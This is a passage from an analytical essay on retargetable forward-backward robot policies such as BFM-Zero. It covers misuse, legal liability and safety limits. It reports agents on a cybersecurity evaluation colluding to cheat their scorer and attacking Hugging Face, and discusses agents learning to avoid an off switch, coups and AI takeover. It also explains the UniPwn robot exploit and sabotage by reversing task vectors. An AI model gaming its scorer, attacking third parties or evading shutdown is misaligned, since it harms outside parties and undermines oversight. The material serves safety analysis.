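The first row describes an FB agent with standard training. It doesn't resist because its predictions contain nothing to resist. No developer deliberately trained it to defer, and the wrong data could make it start resisting.

For example, suppose people sometimes override the robot by remote control during data collection, and the log records the robot's commands even though they had no effect. $F$ could then learn that the robot's actions no longer lead to reward once a person picks up the remote. For many objectives, the robot would score higher by keeping away from that person. Recordings of someone pressing an off switch could have the same effect. An agent might therefore do nothing to prevent a change of task vector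 but still avoid the off switch, because shutdown appears in its data as a physical event and a change of $z$ does not.

A short horizon limits this problem. With BFM-Zero's settings, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 50. If a person would take over in one second, carrying on until then is worth about 32, while spending five seconds escaping and then earning that reward forever is worth about 0.3. The robot would therefore carry on rather than escape, even if it had learned to predict the takeover.

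The same may not be true of a program that chooses the task vectors during a longer task. If the program is a planner or a language model with its own instructions, it may be able to foresee that someone will change those instructions, and it can plan much more than a few seconds ahead. The robot's policy would still accept any task vector, but the program might use the policy to stop people from interfering.

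### Harm that no specifier requested

In a recent case involving language-model agents, serious harm was not part of the assigned task. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to exploit a weakness in a program. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

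*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used the board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research, carried out the investigation with METR. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

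The investigators read the agents' written reasoning to find out why they had joined. The most common reason was to learn how the test's scorer worked, so they could trick or tamper with it. Others were looking for solutions to their tasks, login details or shared infrastructure. Nobody had asked the agents to attack another company. They did it to get a good score, and the information and access they sought would be useful for many other goals as well. In that broad sense, the incident fits the idea of instrumental convergence.

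The agents' behavior fits less well with the prediction that agents will try to keep running. Some agents recruited others to deliberately end their own runs, because submitting an attempt revealed how the scorer worked. For agents cooperating to beat the test, ending a run could be more useful than continuing it. Counting the outcomes available to each agent would not have predicted this. The investigators also found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even though they worked hard to deceive the automated scorer.

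The agents' training probably contributed as well. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups its lessons for alignment under reward hacking and persistence, and describes persistence as valuable but able to amplify misalignment. The investigators called the main model involved the "highly-persistent internal model". So the developer had supplied a model that kept trying when it could not solve its task legitimately, and the test gave it a score to pursue.

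These agents could plan and cooperate over several days, while an FB policy chooses movements with a horizon of about a second. The incident is therefore better evidence about the kind of program that might one day choose a robot's task vectors than about the policy that acts on them.

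## Does the risk move to whoever sets the objective?

The specifier can be a program that chooses task vectors, the company that installs a robot, the person who gives it a job, or a stranger who breaks into its computer. Saying that the risk moves to them can mean that their choices now determine whether the agent does harm, or that they should be held responsible for the harm. Either can be true without the other. For example, a hospital that rents a robot may choose every objective and still have no way of knowing which penalties its task vectors have lost.

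A simple sum makes the claim about harm more exact. Let $p(z)$ be the share of tasks for which specifiers choose the objective $z$, and let $h(z)$ be the harm to expect when the agent pursues it. The expected harm per task is then

$$\sum_z p(z)\,h(z).$$

The developer of a single-purpose agent chooses its objective and trains the agent on it, so the developer largely controls both $p$ and $h$. With a retargetable agent, specifiers control $p$. The developer still strongly influences $h$, because its data, features and training penalties affect what the agent does under every objective.

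Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 task in 1,000 is malicious and that a malicious task injures someone 1 time in 10. The other tasks injure someone 1 time in 10,000, for example because the robot falls over. Malicious and ordinary tasks then each cause about 1 injury per 10,000 tasks. If the developer makes the robot more capable, accidents might halve while malicious tasks succeed twice as often. The total would rise from 2 injuries to 2.5, and malicious tasks would cause 80% of them instead of half. Specifiers behave as before, so the developer's work raised both the total and the specifiers' share of it.

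### What a malicious specifier needs

The mathematics of FB is the same for good and bad purposes. The most general version of Touati and Ollivier's theorem requires only that the reward is bounded and depends on things that $B$ receives as input. The practical difference from a single-purpose agent is that giving an FB agent a new objective takes less work.

| | Training a single-purpose agent | Using a released FB agent |
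|---|---|---|
| Objective | A reward rule | A reward rule, one goal state or a recorded motion |
| Simulator | Usually needed for training | Useful for checking the behaviour |
| Training | Hours or more for each objective | None |
| Skills | Designing rewards, training, transferring the policy to hardware | Running the code and describing the behaviour |
| Robot | Needed | Needed |

RLZero takes about 25 seconds per instruction, so preparing task vectors for 100 harmful ideas would take about 42 minutes, compared with 300 to 500 hours of training for its best competitor. For a humanoid, a pretrained policy probably saves more work by already running on real hardware. Li and colleagues worked to keep BFM-Zero stable on a real robot, and anyone who downloads it benefits from that work.

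A malicious reward loses detail in the task vector like any other, so the resulting behaviour may be unreliable. But the loss doesn't affect all aims equally, because the rare, severe penalties that careful specifiers write are among the easiest parts of a reward to lose. Someone who wants a robot to swing its arms wildly needs only a broad reward for arm speed, which a short task vector is more likely to keep. Attacking a particular person would be much harder with BFM-Zero, because another program would have to find that person and steer the robot towards them.

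### Developer, deployer, user and intruder

The developer's choices, such as the training data, the inputs to $B$ and the decision to publish the weights, affect everyone who later uses the agent. A dishonest developer could also build in a danger that no specifier can remove. Meta Motivo has a built-in preference for human-like movement whatever the task vector is, and a developer could similarly add a preference that specifiers don't know about.

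In *Humanoid Factors*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) expect general-purpose humanoids to serve as base platforms that others customise for manufacturing, care or education. They argue that people who govern such robots must ask whether a robot should act, and "under whose authority", as well as whether it can act safely.

Who sets the objective matters less for a machine with one job. An employee who gets access to a floor-sweeping robot can make it sweep at the wrong time or in the wrong place. The same access to a retargetable agent would let the employee direct it to do anything it is capable of, so deciding who may set the objective becomes one of the deployer's main safety decisions. The deployer may also have to design rewards. A warehouse that wanted the agent to do a new task might have to split the task into phases and write a reward for each, as I-BFM's developers did, but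 probably without a reinforcement learning researcher on staff.

The user may only give an instruction, which a program then turns into a task vector. The user is then responsible for the request but may never see the reward the robot pursues. Liu and colleagues point out that people attribute understanding and social competence to humanoids because they look and move like people, which affects how people instruct them. A parent might tell a robot to keep a child away from the stove and assume that it knows what a child and a stove are. If BFM-Zero controlled the robot, the policy's inputs would represent neither. It would make little sense to say that the risk had moved to the parent, who has the least information of anyone involved.

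An intruder needs access to the objective input, which has sometimes been easy to get on real humanoids. In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw they called UniPwn in several Unitree robots, including the G1, the humanoid that runs BFM-Zero. The robots' Bluetooth setup service used the same encryption keys on every machine. An attacker within radio range could put a command in the field for the Wi-Fi network's name, and the robot would run it with administrator rights. An infected robot could then infect others nearby. Unitree said later that month that it had fixed most of the problems.

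UniPwn gave an intruder control of the robot's computer, whether or not the robot had a retargetable policy. The intruder could also use that control to install BFM-Zero. If such a policy is already running, the attack is easier to carry out and harder to notice. A task vector of 256 numbers takes up about one kilobyte, and replacing it doesn't change the trained networks, so a security check that only looks for changes to the networks would miss it.

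A developer could make the objective input harder to misuse by keeping $B$ private, since the robot needs only the policy network and a task vector while it moves. Touati and Ollivier show that an exact pair of functions $F$ and $B$ is never unique. If $C$ is any invertible matrix, then

$$(CF)^\top\left((C^\top)^{-1}B\right) = F^\top B,$$

so another pair makes exactly the same predictions, with the task vectors relabelled to match. The same list of numbers can therefore mean different things to two separately trained agents. In the three-state environment, one agent might have $B(s_1) = (0,1,0)$ and $B(s_2) = (0,0,1)$, and another might have them the other way round. The task vector $(0,1,0)$ sends the first agent to $s_1$ and the second to $s_2$. An intruder without $B$ has no direct way to work out which numbers stand for which behaviour.

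This protection is limited, because an intruder with a copy of the policy could try out task vectors in a simulator. Sabotage is even easier, and the intruder doesn't need to know what the numbers in $z$ mean. The task vector is linear in the reward, so reversing every sign in $z$ gives the task vector for the opposite reward. If the owner has set the reward $(0,1,-1)$, the agent goes to $s_1$. After the reversal it goes to $s_2$, the state the owner most wanted it to avoid. Secrecy is no longer possible for BFM-Zero, because Li and colleagues published the code for calculating task vectors and the weights are public.

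### The argument that someone will redirect it

porby, whose hopes for goal-agnostic systems are mainly about language models, thinks a strong one should be treated as riskier than nuclear weapons. In a 2023 discussion of the FAQ, porby put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 30% and attributed 75–80% of it to misuse. That is a 23–24% chance of catastrophe through misuse.

The 75–80% figure includes mistakes by well-meaning people, some of whom would be developers, as well as malicious use. When one reader described a powerful system causing a disaster because nobody, including the system itself, had checked the consequences of its actions carefully enough, porby counted this as accidental misuse by humans. The figure is also a personal judgement about systems far more capable than today's humanoids.

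Another reader argued that people would not leave a system without goals for long. If giving it a goal is easy and could bring great power, wealth or status, someone will do it, and a single defector may be enough to cause a catastrophe. porby replied that people will and should turn such systems into agents with goals, because that makes them useful. They disagreed about whether people would do it carefully. porby expects the safer methods to be more useful too, so developers would gain little by abandoning them.

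An FB agent needs no such conversion, because accepting a goal is its normal function. This ease of use strengthens the reader's argument, but the motive is weaker because few people will gain great power by controlling how a humanoid walks.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a related argument about power in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems can do the same work and obey a few leaders, that check disappears. *AI-enabled coups* also warns about systems with secret loyalties, and about small groups that have exclusive access to the most capable AI.

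An FB policy cannot refuse an objective based on who set it or why. If robots running such a policy could one day do a soldier's physical work, whoever controlled their task vectors would not have to persuade them to obey. The developer could also be the one who seizes power, since it might keep access to every copy. Moving control of the objective from the developer to the specifier gives little protection if the two are the same.

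Publishing the weights gives a malicious person the same agent as everyone else, but it also prevents any one group from having exclusive access to it. Keeping them private makes small-scale misuse harder and leaves more control with the developer. One reader of the FAQ could not see how a fully modifiable open system could be consistently safe. porby agreed that, at the extreme, open release would give everyone a button that could end the world. For a policy that controls only body movements, open release is much less dangerous and a monopoly would confer much less power.

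The danger from a human specifier is also partly linked to the danger that an AI pursues its own aims. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it much easier for misaligned systems to take power themselves, because the plotter would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to control it. If the commenter is right, a malicious specifier can bring back risks from training that the developer had expected human oversight to contain.

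### What the specifier cannot change

People also choose fixed objectives, so human error and bad intentions are risks even when an agent can't be retargeted. Retargeting changes how far each mistake spreads. If a developer trains a single-purpose agent on the wrong reward, every copy behaves wrongly until the developer replaces the policy. If a specifier sets a bad task vector, it affects only the robots that receive it, and the specifier can replace it within seconds. But a mistake in $B$ affects every copy and can distort many objectives at once. The developer of a retargetable agent is therefore responsible for fewer objectives, but its errors can affect more of them.

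The specifier also can't ask for things that the developer left out. With BFM-Zero, for example, a plan that involves other objects or takes minutes has to come from a person or another program. If that program is a language model, how its developer trained it also affects which requests it carries out, so not all of the risk moves to the person who typed the request.

The estimate falls further because someone with a G1 can already steer it with a remote control, and many cheaper objects are more dangerous than a walking robot. An FB policy adds a wider range of whole-body movements, which matters for misuse only if a harmful plan needs them. I-BFM, which can carry, push and kick a box, makes more such plans possible than BFM-Zero does. But these robots still act only on objects and bodies within reach. They can't move money, give orders or run a government department, and Davidson, Finnveden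 and Hadshar's argument depends on AI that can do that kind of work.

In their 2021 checklist, Touati and Ollivier said the method's potential impact was comparable to that of reinforcement learning in general, because the work was theoretical and its methods fully generic. This is reasonable as a statement about which objectives are possible, since someone with enough time, skill and equipment could already train an agent on a harmful reward. But it ignores how much of those resources each new objective requires. That omission mattered little in practice in 2021, when the agents moved through mazes and played Ms. Pac-Man. It is harder to defend for a downloadable policy that controls a humanoid.

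### What attackers do with systems they can redirect

There seem to be no published cases of someone using an FB robot to cause harm, so the best evidence on people who deliberately set harmful objectives comes from language-model agents. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) about attackers who use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI models carry out cyberattacks with little human help. Their developers intended them for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses. To use one against someone else, the operator only has to name a different target. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, these agents are doing what their operators want.

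*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers reportedly used Artex, the framework currently getting the most attention, against the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to widely available frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to models that attackers are not supposed to have. Restricting access to a model therefore helps only if attackers cannot get around the restriction, and publishing the model's weights removes the restriction altogether.

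According to the NCSC, the tools give a typical attacker no new capability, and none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. The agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run at scale. In the earlier sum, easy redirection seems to have raised $p$, the share of harmful objectives, more than it has raised the harm from a single attack.

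The risk also depends on the victims' choices. The NCSC believes ordinary good security could have prevented nearly everything it has seen. It finds the current frameworks easy to detect because they are so noisy, but warns that future versions may be stealthier. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

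These attacks support the view that some people will misuse a capable system if it is easy to redirect. But their rate can't be used to predict how often robots will be misused, because an attacker can run thousands of copies of a program against targets in other countries, while each misused robot has to be near its victim. Hacked robots are partly an exception. A flaw like UniPwn that spreads from robot to robot would let one intruder set the objectives of many machines without owning any.

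### Who answers in law

A reader of the FAQ gave the example of a trading firm that tells an AI to maximise its profits. If the AI breaks the law and hides it well, the firm keeps the money and other people are harmed. porby replied that this is possible, but expects many visible failures early on. porby thinks liability for such failures, along with the desire for a working product, will make irresponsible companies take some care, but says this doesn't guarantee safety. Liability can deter a specifier only if someone notices the harm and the law holds the specifier responsible for it.

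Under European Union law, legal responsibility can move to the party that changes an AI system's purpose. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of its provider. The Act counts uses in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure as high-risk. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then releases the original provider from that role for that system.

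The Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so whether a new task vector changes that purpose depends on those documents. If a company sells a humanoid that will "pursue any objective", a customer who sets a new reward is probably using it as intended. If the instructions limit the robot to moving boxes, a gas supplier that uses it to close emergency valves has changed its purpose and may have made the system high-risk. The more broadly a company advertises a retargetable agent, the more legal responsibility it is likely to keep. This follows from the Act's definition, but no court has yet applied that definition to such an agent.

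The original provider normally has to help the new one by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The new provider of an FB agent would need this help, for example to find out which rewards the features can't express. But this duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the manual could be enough, and the new provider could then be responsible for an agent it has no means of understanding.

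None of this applies yet. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 25 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their area of use. The date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to a law firm's summary, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

Even then, the rule may not cover most robots. White & Case reports that the 2026 amendments took machinery off the list of products whose safety components must meet the full high-risk requirements. The EU moved it to a group whose rules further legislation has to set. The amended Act doesn't apply Article 25 to systems that are high-risk because of products in that group. If a humanoid's control policy is high-risk only as part of a machine, a specifier could give it a dangerous new purpose without becoming its provider under the Act.

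The classification also starts from the provider's plans. Recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that an AI system has a safety function if the provider intended it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A customer who later rewards a robot for keeping workers away from a saw has given it a safety job, but not a safety function in the recital's sense. But the definition also covers components whose failure would endanger people, so a policy that keeps a heavy robot upright could qualify on that ground.

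A separate rule for general-purpose AI models depends on computing power. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Retargeting without training would fall far below that threshold. Touati and colleagues trained on a million batches of 1,024 transitions, or about a billion in total, while computing a task vector takes about 10,000 scored states. That is roughly one hundred-thousandth as many, and training also takes extra computation to adjust the networks.

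The guidelines are aimed mainly at large models that generate language, images or video, so they would probably not cover a humanoid controller. But using computing power to decide who is responsible assumes that a large change in what a model does requires a lot of training. That assumption can fail for an FB agent, where reversing the signs of a few hundred numbers can turn the objective into its opposite.

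The EU has divided responsibility differently for one kind of misuse. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers providers that intended their systems for this purpose, and providers whose systems lack reasonable safeguards, if such output is foreseeable and users can reproduce it without significant technical changes. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such material.

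The provider therefore can't pass all the responsibility to the person who typed the request. Under European Union guidance in the same regulation's recitals, it also matters how the provider released the system. A provider that keeps control through a website can follow up reports of misuse, which is much harder after an open release. The ban doesn't cover violence by robots, but its test would suit a retargetable agent better than Article 25 does, because it depends on what users can foreseeably make the system do. The provider of an agent that accepts any reward can hardly claim that harmful objectives were unforeseeable.

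The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closest to covering an injury by a robot. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product was defective.

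Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer. Setting a new objective for a retargetable robot would probably not count as a substantial modification, because the manufacturer designed the robot for that and should have included it in its risk assessment. Installing a different control policy is more likely to count if it creates new hazards. The directive excludes free and open-source software that its authors supply outside any commercial activity, so researchers who give away a policy on those terms would normally not be liable, though a manufacturer that builds the same policy into a robot it sells can be liable.

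Suppose an intruder uses a Bluetooth flaw to reverse a robot's task vector, and the robot falls on a visitor. The intruder has committed a crime but may never be found. The visitor can still claim against the manufacturer if poor security made the robot defective, and the directive doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability when a third party contributed to the damage. If the robot's owner had replaced the original software with a free policy from the internet, the manufacturer could argue that its own product didn't cause the fall. The visitor might then have to show under national negligence law that the owner had been careless.

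## Can limits be built in that hold whatever the objective?

A developer who can't choose the robot's objectives may still be able to limit what they lead to. If no task vector could make the robot fall on someone, for example, the injured visitor would have no claim to make. How well a limit holds depends on how much access the specifier has. A specifier who uses the robot through an app can only send it objectives, while one who has the weights can also retrain the networks and delete any program that runs around them.

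| Where the limit acts | Example | Can a new objective get round it? | Can someone with the weights remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Penalty for forbidden states | Yes, by outweighing or cancelling it | Yes, at once |
| Optimisation | Budget for expected harm | Less easily, because the penalty adjusts | Yes, at once if the penalty applies only when the agent acts |
| Representation | $B$ receives only part of the state | Only indirectly | Yes, by retraining |
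| Learned behaviour | Preference for recorded movements | Partly | Yes, by retraining |
| Outside the policy | Filter that blocks unsafe actions | Not if the filter works | Yes, unless it is in separate hardware |

The last two columns are inferences from how each method works, not test results.

### Penalties in the objective

The cheapest limit is a program that subtracts the $B$ of each forbidden state from every task vector a specifier sends.

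A large enough reward can outweigh any penalty for breaking a limit. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in two steps by crossing a forbidden cell, or in four by going round it. If the robot receives a reward of 1 per step once it reaches the goal, and the discount factor is 0.9, the goal is worth 9 by the short route and 7.29 by the long one. A penalty of 2 for crossing is more than the 1.71 the robot would gain, so it goes round. If whoever sets the next objective doubles the reward for the goal, the gain rises to 3.42 and the robot crosses.

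A program could rescale all task vectors to the same length before subtracting the penalty, so that a specifier gains nothing by using larger numbers. But the specifier could still reward the forbidden cell and cancel some or all of the penalty.

Penalties are hard to set even for one known objective. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong note in *SB-TRPO* (2025) that small penalties often lead to unsafe policies and large ones to policies too cautious to finish the task. With a retargetable agent, the right penalty size can also change with every objective.

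### Costs kept apart from rewards

In a *constrained* Markov decision process, the agent receives a separate cost for unwanted events. It maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost below a budget $b$. The usual method is to subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward and adjust $\lambda$ until the agent stays within budget.

Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, combine this idea with successor features. Their method, SafeDSR, learns one set of successor features $\psi$ and two sets of weights, $w_r$ for reward and $w_c$ for cost. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

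$$\psi(s,a)^\top w_r - \lambda\left(\psi(s,a)^\top w_c - b\right).$$

After each episode, the program raises $\lambda$ if the agent went over budget and lowers it if the agent stayed under. It uses $\lambda$ only to choose actions, so the successor features don't have to change when $\lambda$ does.

For example, suppose the budget is 5. One action has a reward of 8 and a cost of 7, and a second has a reward of 6 and a cost of 4. With $\lambda = 1$, they score 6 and 7, so the agent takes the second. If a new objective multiplies every reward by 10, the scores become 78 and 61, and the agent switches to the first action, which exceeds the budget. $\lambda$ then rises, and the agent returns to the second action once $\lambda$ passes 6.7. A specifier therefore can't outweigh the limit permanently, but the agent exceeds it until $\lambda$ has risen enough.

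Girstl and colleagues tested SafeDSR in simulated grids where the agent had to reach a goal without spending more than 5 steps in costly cells. In a one-room grid, it succeeded in about 70% of episodes, while the best rivals exceeded 80%. It was the only method to exceed 60% with two rooms and 30% with three. The comparison favours SafeDSR, because the researchers tuned it but ran most of its rivals with default settings.

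The SafeDSR agent also adapted its paths when the costly cells were rearranged from a diamond to a square after training, and it needed to update only its reward and cost weights. So far, SafeDSR works only with a small set of possible actions. It also learns its features partly from rewards and costs, so it is not a zero-shot agent.

An earlier paper, *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), adds a safety constraint to generalised policy improvement. Its method uses $\lambda$ to set how much the safety score counts, and estimates it from how the stored policies would score on the new task, without training a new policy. In a four-room grid, this led to fewer failures than ignoring safety ($\lambda = 0$) or adding the safety score to the reward ($\lambda = 1$). The method assumes that some mixture of the stored policies can satisfy the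 constraint. Someone with the weights could remove the limit by setting $\lambda$ to 0.

Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, penalise unpredictable returns instead. Their agent scores each stored policy by approximately

$$\psi(s,a)^\top w + \frac{\beta}{2}\, w^\top \Sigma(s,a)\, w,$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how much the feature totals vary and a negative $\beta$ makes the agent cautious. The second term stays the same if a specifier reverses every sign in $w$, so the agent is equally cautious about an objective and its opposite. But the term penalises uncertainty, not harm, and a policy that is certain to hurt someone may have no variance at all. The agent can also avoid uncertain benefits. In Feng and colleagues' tests, it ignored objects that gave a reward only 5% of the time.

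An FB agent can also predict costs. If $z_c$ is the task vector for the cost, $F(s,a,z)^\top z_c$ is the expected cost of the policy for any $z$. Before the robot moves, a program could raise $\lambda$ in $z_r - \lambda z_c$ until the predicted cost is within budget. In the two-route example, it would stop just past 1.71 for the first specifier and 3.42 for the second. This is an inference from the FB equations, and the method works only if $z_c$ preserves the cost, which it may not if the cost is rare.

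Budgets also limit only the average, so a budget of 0.1 collisions per run still allows a collision in one run out of ten. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that two standard constrained methods do not guarantee that any particular run is safe, and that errors can push even the average over budget. Wagner and colleagues argue that such budgets suit things like battery use, while a robot working near people should have no collisions at all. With finitely many states, the ideal version of their training rule converges to the best policy that never violates the safety constraint, if such a policy exists. The practical version guarantees only small local improvements, and it trains one policy for one reward. A retargetable agent would need the same result for every policy it can run.

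### Limits on how the agent spends its time

Some limits can't be expressed as a score for each state. Suppose a robot's time near a staircase counts as harmful only once it exceeds 10% of its total time. The penalty for one more second there then depends on how long the robot has already spent there. Soft FB can represent such an objective because it accepts any differentiable function of the share of time the agent spends in each state.

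To do this, Soft FB learns policies with different amounts of randomness. A task vector of length 0 gives a completely random policy, and the policies become more predictable as the length approaches 1. In theory, the full set of policies contains one arbitrarily close to the best for any such objective. After training, a program searches the task vectors for a good policy, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the search will find one.

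Soft FB can express more kinds of limits, but whoever specifies the objective can still leave them out. It also suits gradual limits better than absolute ones. Every exact Soft FB policy gives each action a nonzero probability, so the policy can make a forbidden action very unlikely but cannot rule it out.

### Objectives that the agent cannot represent

Touati and Ollivier proposed training $B$ on part of the state to make learning easier. The same restriction could serve as a safety limit, although they don't suggest this. If $B$ gives the same output for two states, no task vector can assign one a higher reward than the other.

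Suppose a care-home robot's $B$ receives only the positions of the robot and a tray, while $F$ and the policy also receive the positions of people. A specifier can ask the robot to take the tray to a table, but cannot directly reward it for following or hitting someone. Unlike a penalty, this limit doesn't depend on the size of the reward. Someone with the weights can't remove it by choosing a different $z$ and would have to retrain the networks with data that include people.

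The same restriction prevents the specifier from telling the robot to keep away from people. It limits the robot's goals but not how it achieves them. Since the policy can see people, it may learn to push someone aside if that gets the tray to the table sooner. A specifier who knows where someone is sitting can also send the robot there. And a program that keeps changing the task vector may get around the limit altogether, as one did to make BFM-Zero open a door.

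The developer could give $B$ information about people but let specifiers use only the features that don't depend on that information. The developer's own program would use the remaining features to penalise collisions. This would work as long as the weights stayed private, but anyone who obtained them could use those same features to target people.

### Limits in what the agent learns to do

Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero have a built-in bias towards recorded human movement. This discourages strange movements, but human-like movements, such as punches, aren't necessarily safe.

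If a developer removed punches from the recordings, Meta Motivo would be less likely to punch but would still be able to. It also gathers its own experience in a simulator, where it could learn what happens when it swings an arm quickly.

If an agent learns only from a fixed dataset, leaving out dangerous situations may stop it from learning how to cause them. But the agent also can't learn to avoid them, like the household robot with no stairs in its data. Girstl and colleagues found a related problem when they swapped the safe and unsafe areas of their grid. Some agents got worse with further training, probably because they had avoided the unsafe areas before and had no good features for them.

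A developer could also try to delete a skill from a finished policy. This would probably be hard to do cleanly in an FB agent, because one network produces the behaviour for every task vector. The developer could retrain the network to stand still when given a task vector for kicking. But nearby vectors might still produce a kick, and a program could perhaps assemble one from separate requests to balance on one leg and swing a foot. This argument is based on the structure of FB, and only an experiment could show how much of the skill would survive.

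### Limits outside the policy

A separate program can check an objective before the robot pursues it. It can search a written rule for forbidden terms, but this doesn't work for objectives given as demonstrations or ready-made task vectors. A more general check calculates the fitted reward, $B(s)^\top z$, for a list of dangerous states and rejects the task vector $z$ if any of them scores highly. This check still misses harm done on the way to a harmless goal.

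A series of individually acceptable steps can also add up to harmful behaviour, as Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) point out in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*. Their paper is about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, but a robot could have the same problem if a program sends it a new task vector every second. Ramnauth and colleagues use a second model that monitors the whole interaction and can block, redo or redirect the first model's next step. They have used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming students in schools. They don't claim that it is an absolute guarantee.

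The developer can also accept only task vectors from an approved list. This is much stricter and makes each behaviour easier to check in advance, but the agent can no longer be pointed at an arbitrary reward. The checks would also have to cover switching between behaviours. With 100 approved vectors and a choice of vector every second, there are $100^{10}$ possible ten-second sequences.

A *shield*, or action filter, acts after the policy proposes an action and replaces that action if it would lead to danger. Since the filter doesn't need to know the objective, it comes closest to a limit that holds whatever the specifier wants. But it has to act while a safe action is still available. A humanoid in the middle of a step may be unable to stop, so blocking the final movement before a collision can be too late.

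Wagner and colleagues note that shields usually need an accurate model of how the system moves. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) says such safeguards are hard to build for complex machines, because the designer must show that the machine can always stay safe with the limited force its motors provide.

Rabiei and colleagues' own approach is to train a safe policy on a simplified model and let a conventional controller carry out its commands. ("Zero-shot" in their title refers to moving from the simplified model to the full one, not to new rewards.) If the policy stays safe in the simplified model with probability at least $1-\delta$, it stays safe in the full one with probability at least

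$$1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\left(e_0 + \beta D\right).$$

Here $e_0$ is the controller's initial error, $D$ is the total change in the commands, and the other constants describe how quickly errors fade and how much they matter. With $\delta = 0.01$, $L = \beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $e_0 = 0$, the guarantee is 97% if $D = 1$ and 79% if $D = 10$. The demonstration used a simulated quadrotor with one task. For a retargetable agent, the guarantee would probably vary with the objective, because some objectives require more abrupt movements than others.

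Someone with the weights can run the policy without the filter. A speed or force limit in the motor controllers is harder to remove, because it still applies if the owner installs a different policy. The limit also restricts useful work, since a robot too weak to hurt anyone may be unable to lift a person out of bed.

### Can the agent measure its own side effects?

A specifier who asks for a clean room probably also wants the vase left intact, but may not think to say so. One way to protect things that nobody mentioned is to penalise the agent for changing what it could do later. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested a method called *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which uses the reward

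$$r_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i^*(s,a) - Q_i^*(s,\varnothing)\right| .$$

$Q_i^*$ is the best return the agent could get under some other reward $r_i$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. The agent normally has to learn each $Q_i^*$ separately. An FB agent already estimates $Q_i^*$ as $F(s,a,z_i)^\top z_i$ for any task vector $z_i$, so it could calculate the penalty without further training. This too is an inference, since Turner and colleagues didn't use FB.

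The three-state environment shows that the penalty discourages large changes to the agent's options, whether the changes are good or bad. Suppose the three other rewards each pay 1 in a different state, and doing nothing means staying at $s_0$ for a step. With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent could earn 2, 1 and 1 under the three rewards after doing nothing. If it goes to $s_1$ instead, these amounts become 0, 2 and 0, an average change of 4/3. Going to $s_2$ gives the same average change, even if $s_1$ holds a prize and $s_2$ is a disaster.

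Turner and colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a game in which the agent creates or removes patterns of cells and should leave other patterns alone. With just one automatically generated extra reward, AUP reduced side effects to between 28% and about 75% of those from ordinary training, depending on the task, but it earned less reward in one of the four tasks. When they made $\lambda$ too large, the agent stopped moving.

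Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward an agent for remaining able to reach many possible goals. This reward alone can make the agent interfere with other people. For example, it may take away food that someone is eating, because once the food is eaten, the agent can't complete future tasks involving it. To prevent this, they ignore future tasks that would also have become impossible if the agent had followed a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere if actions have predictable results.

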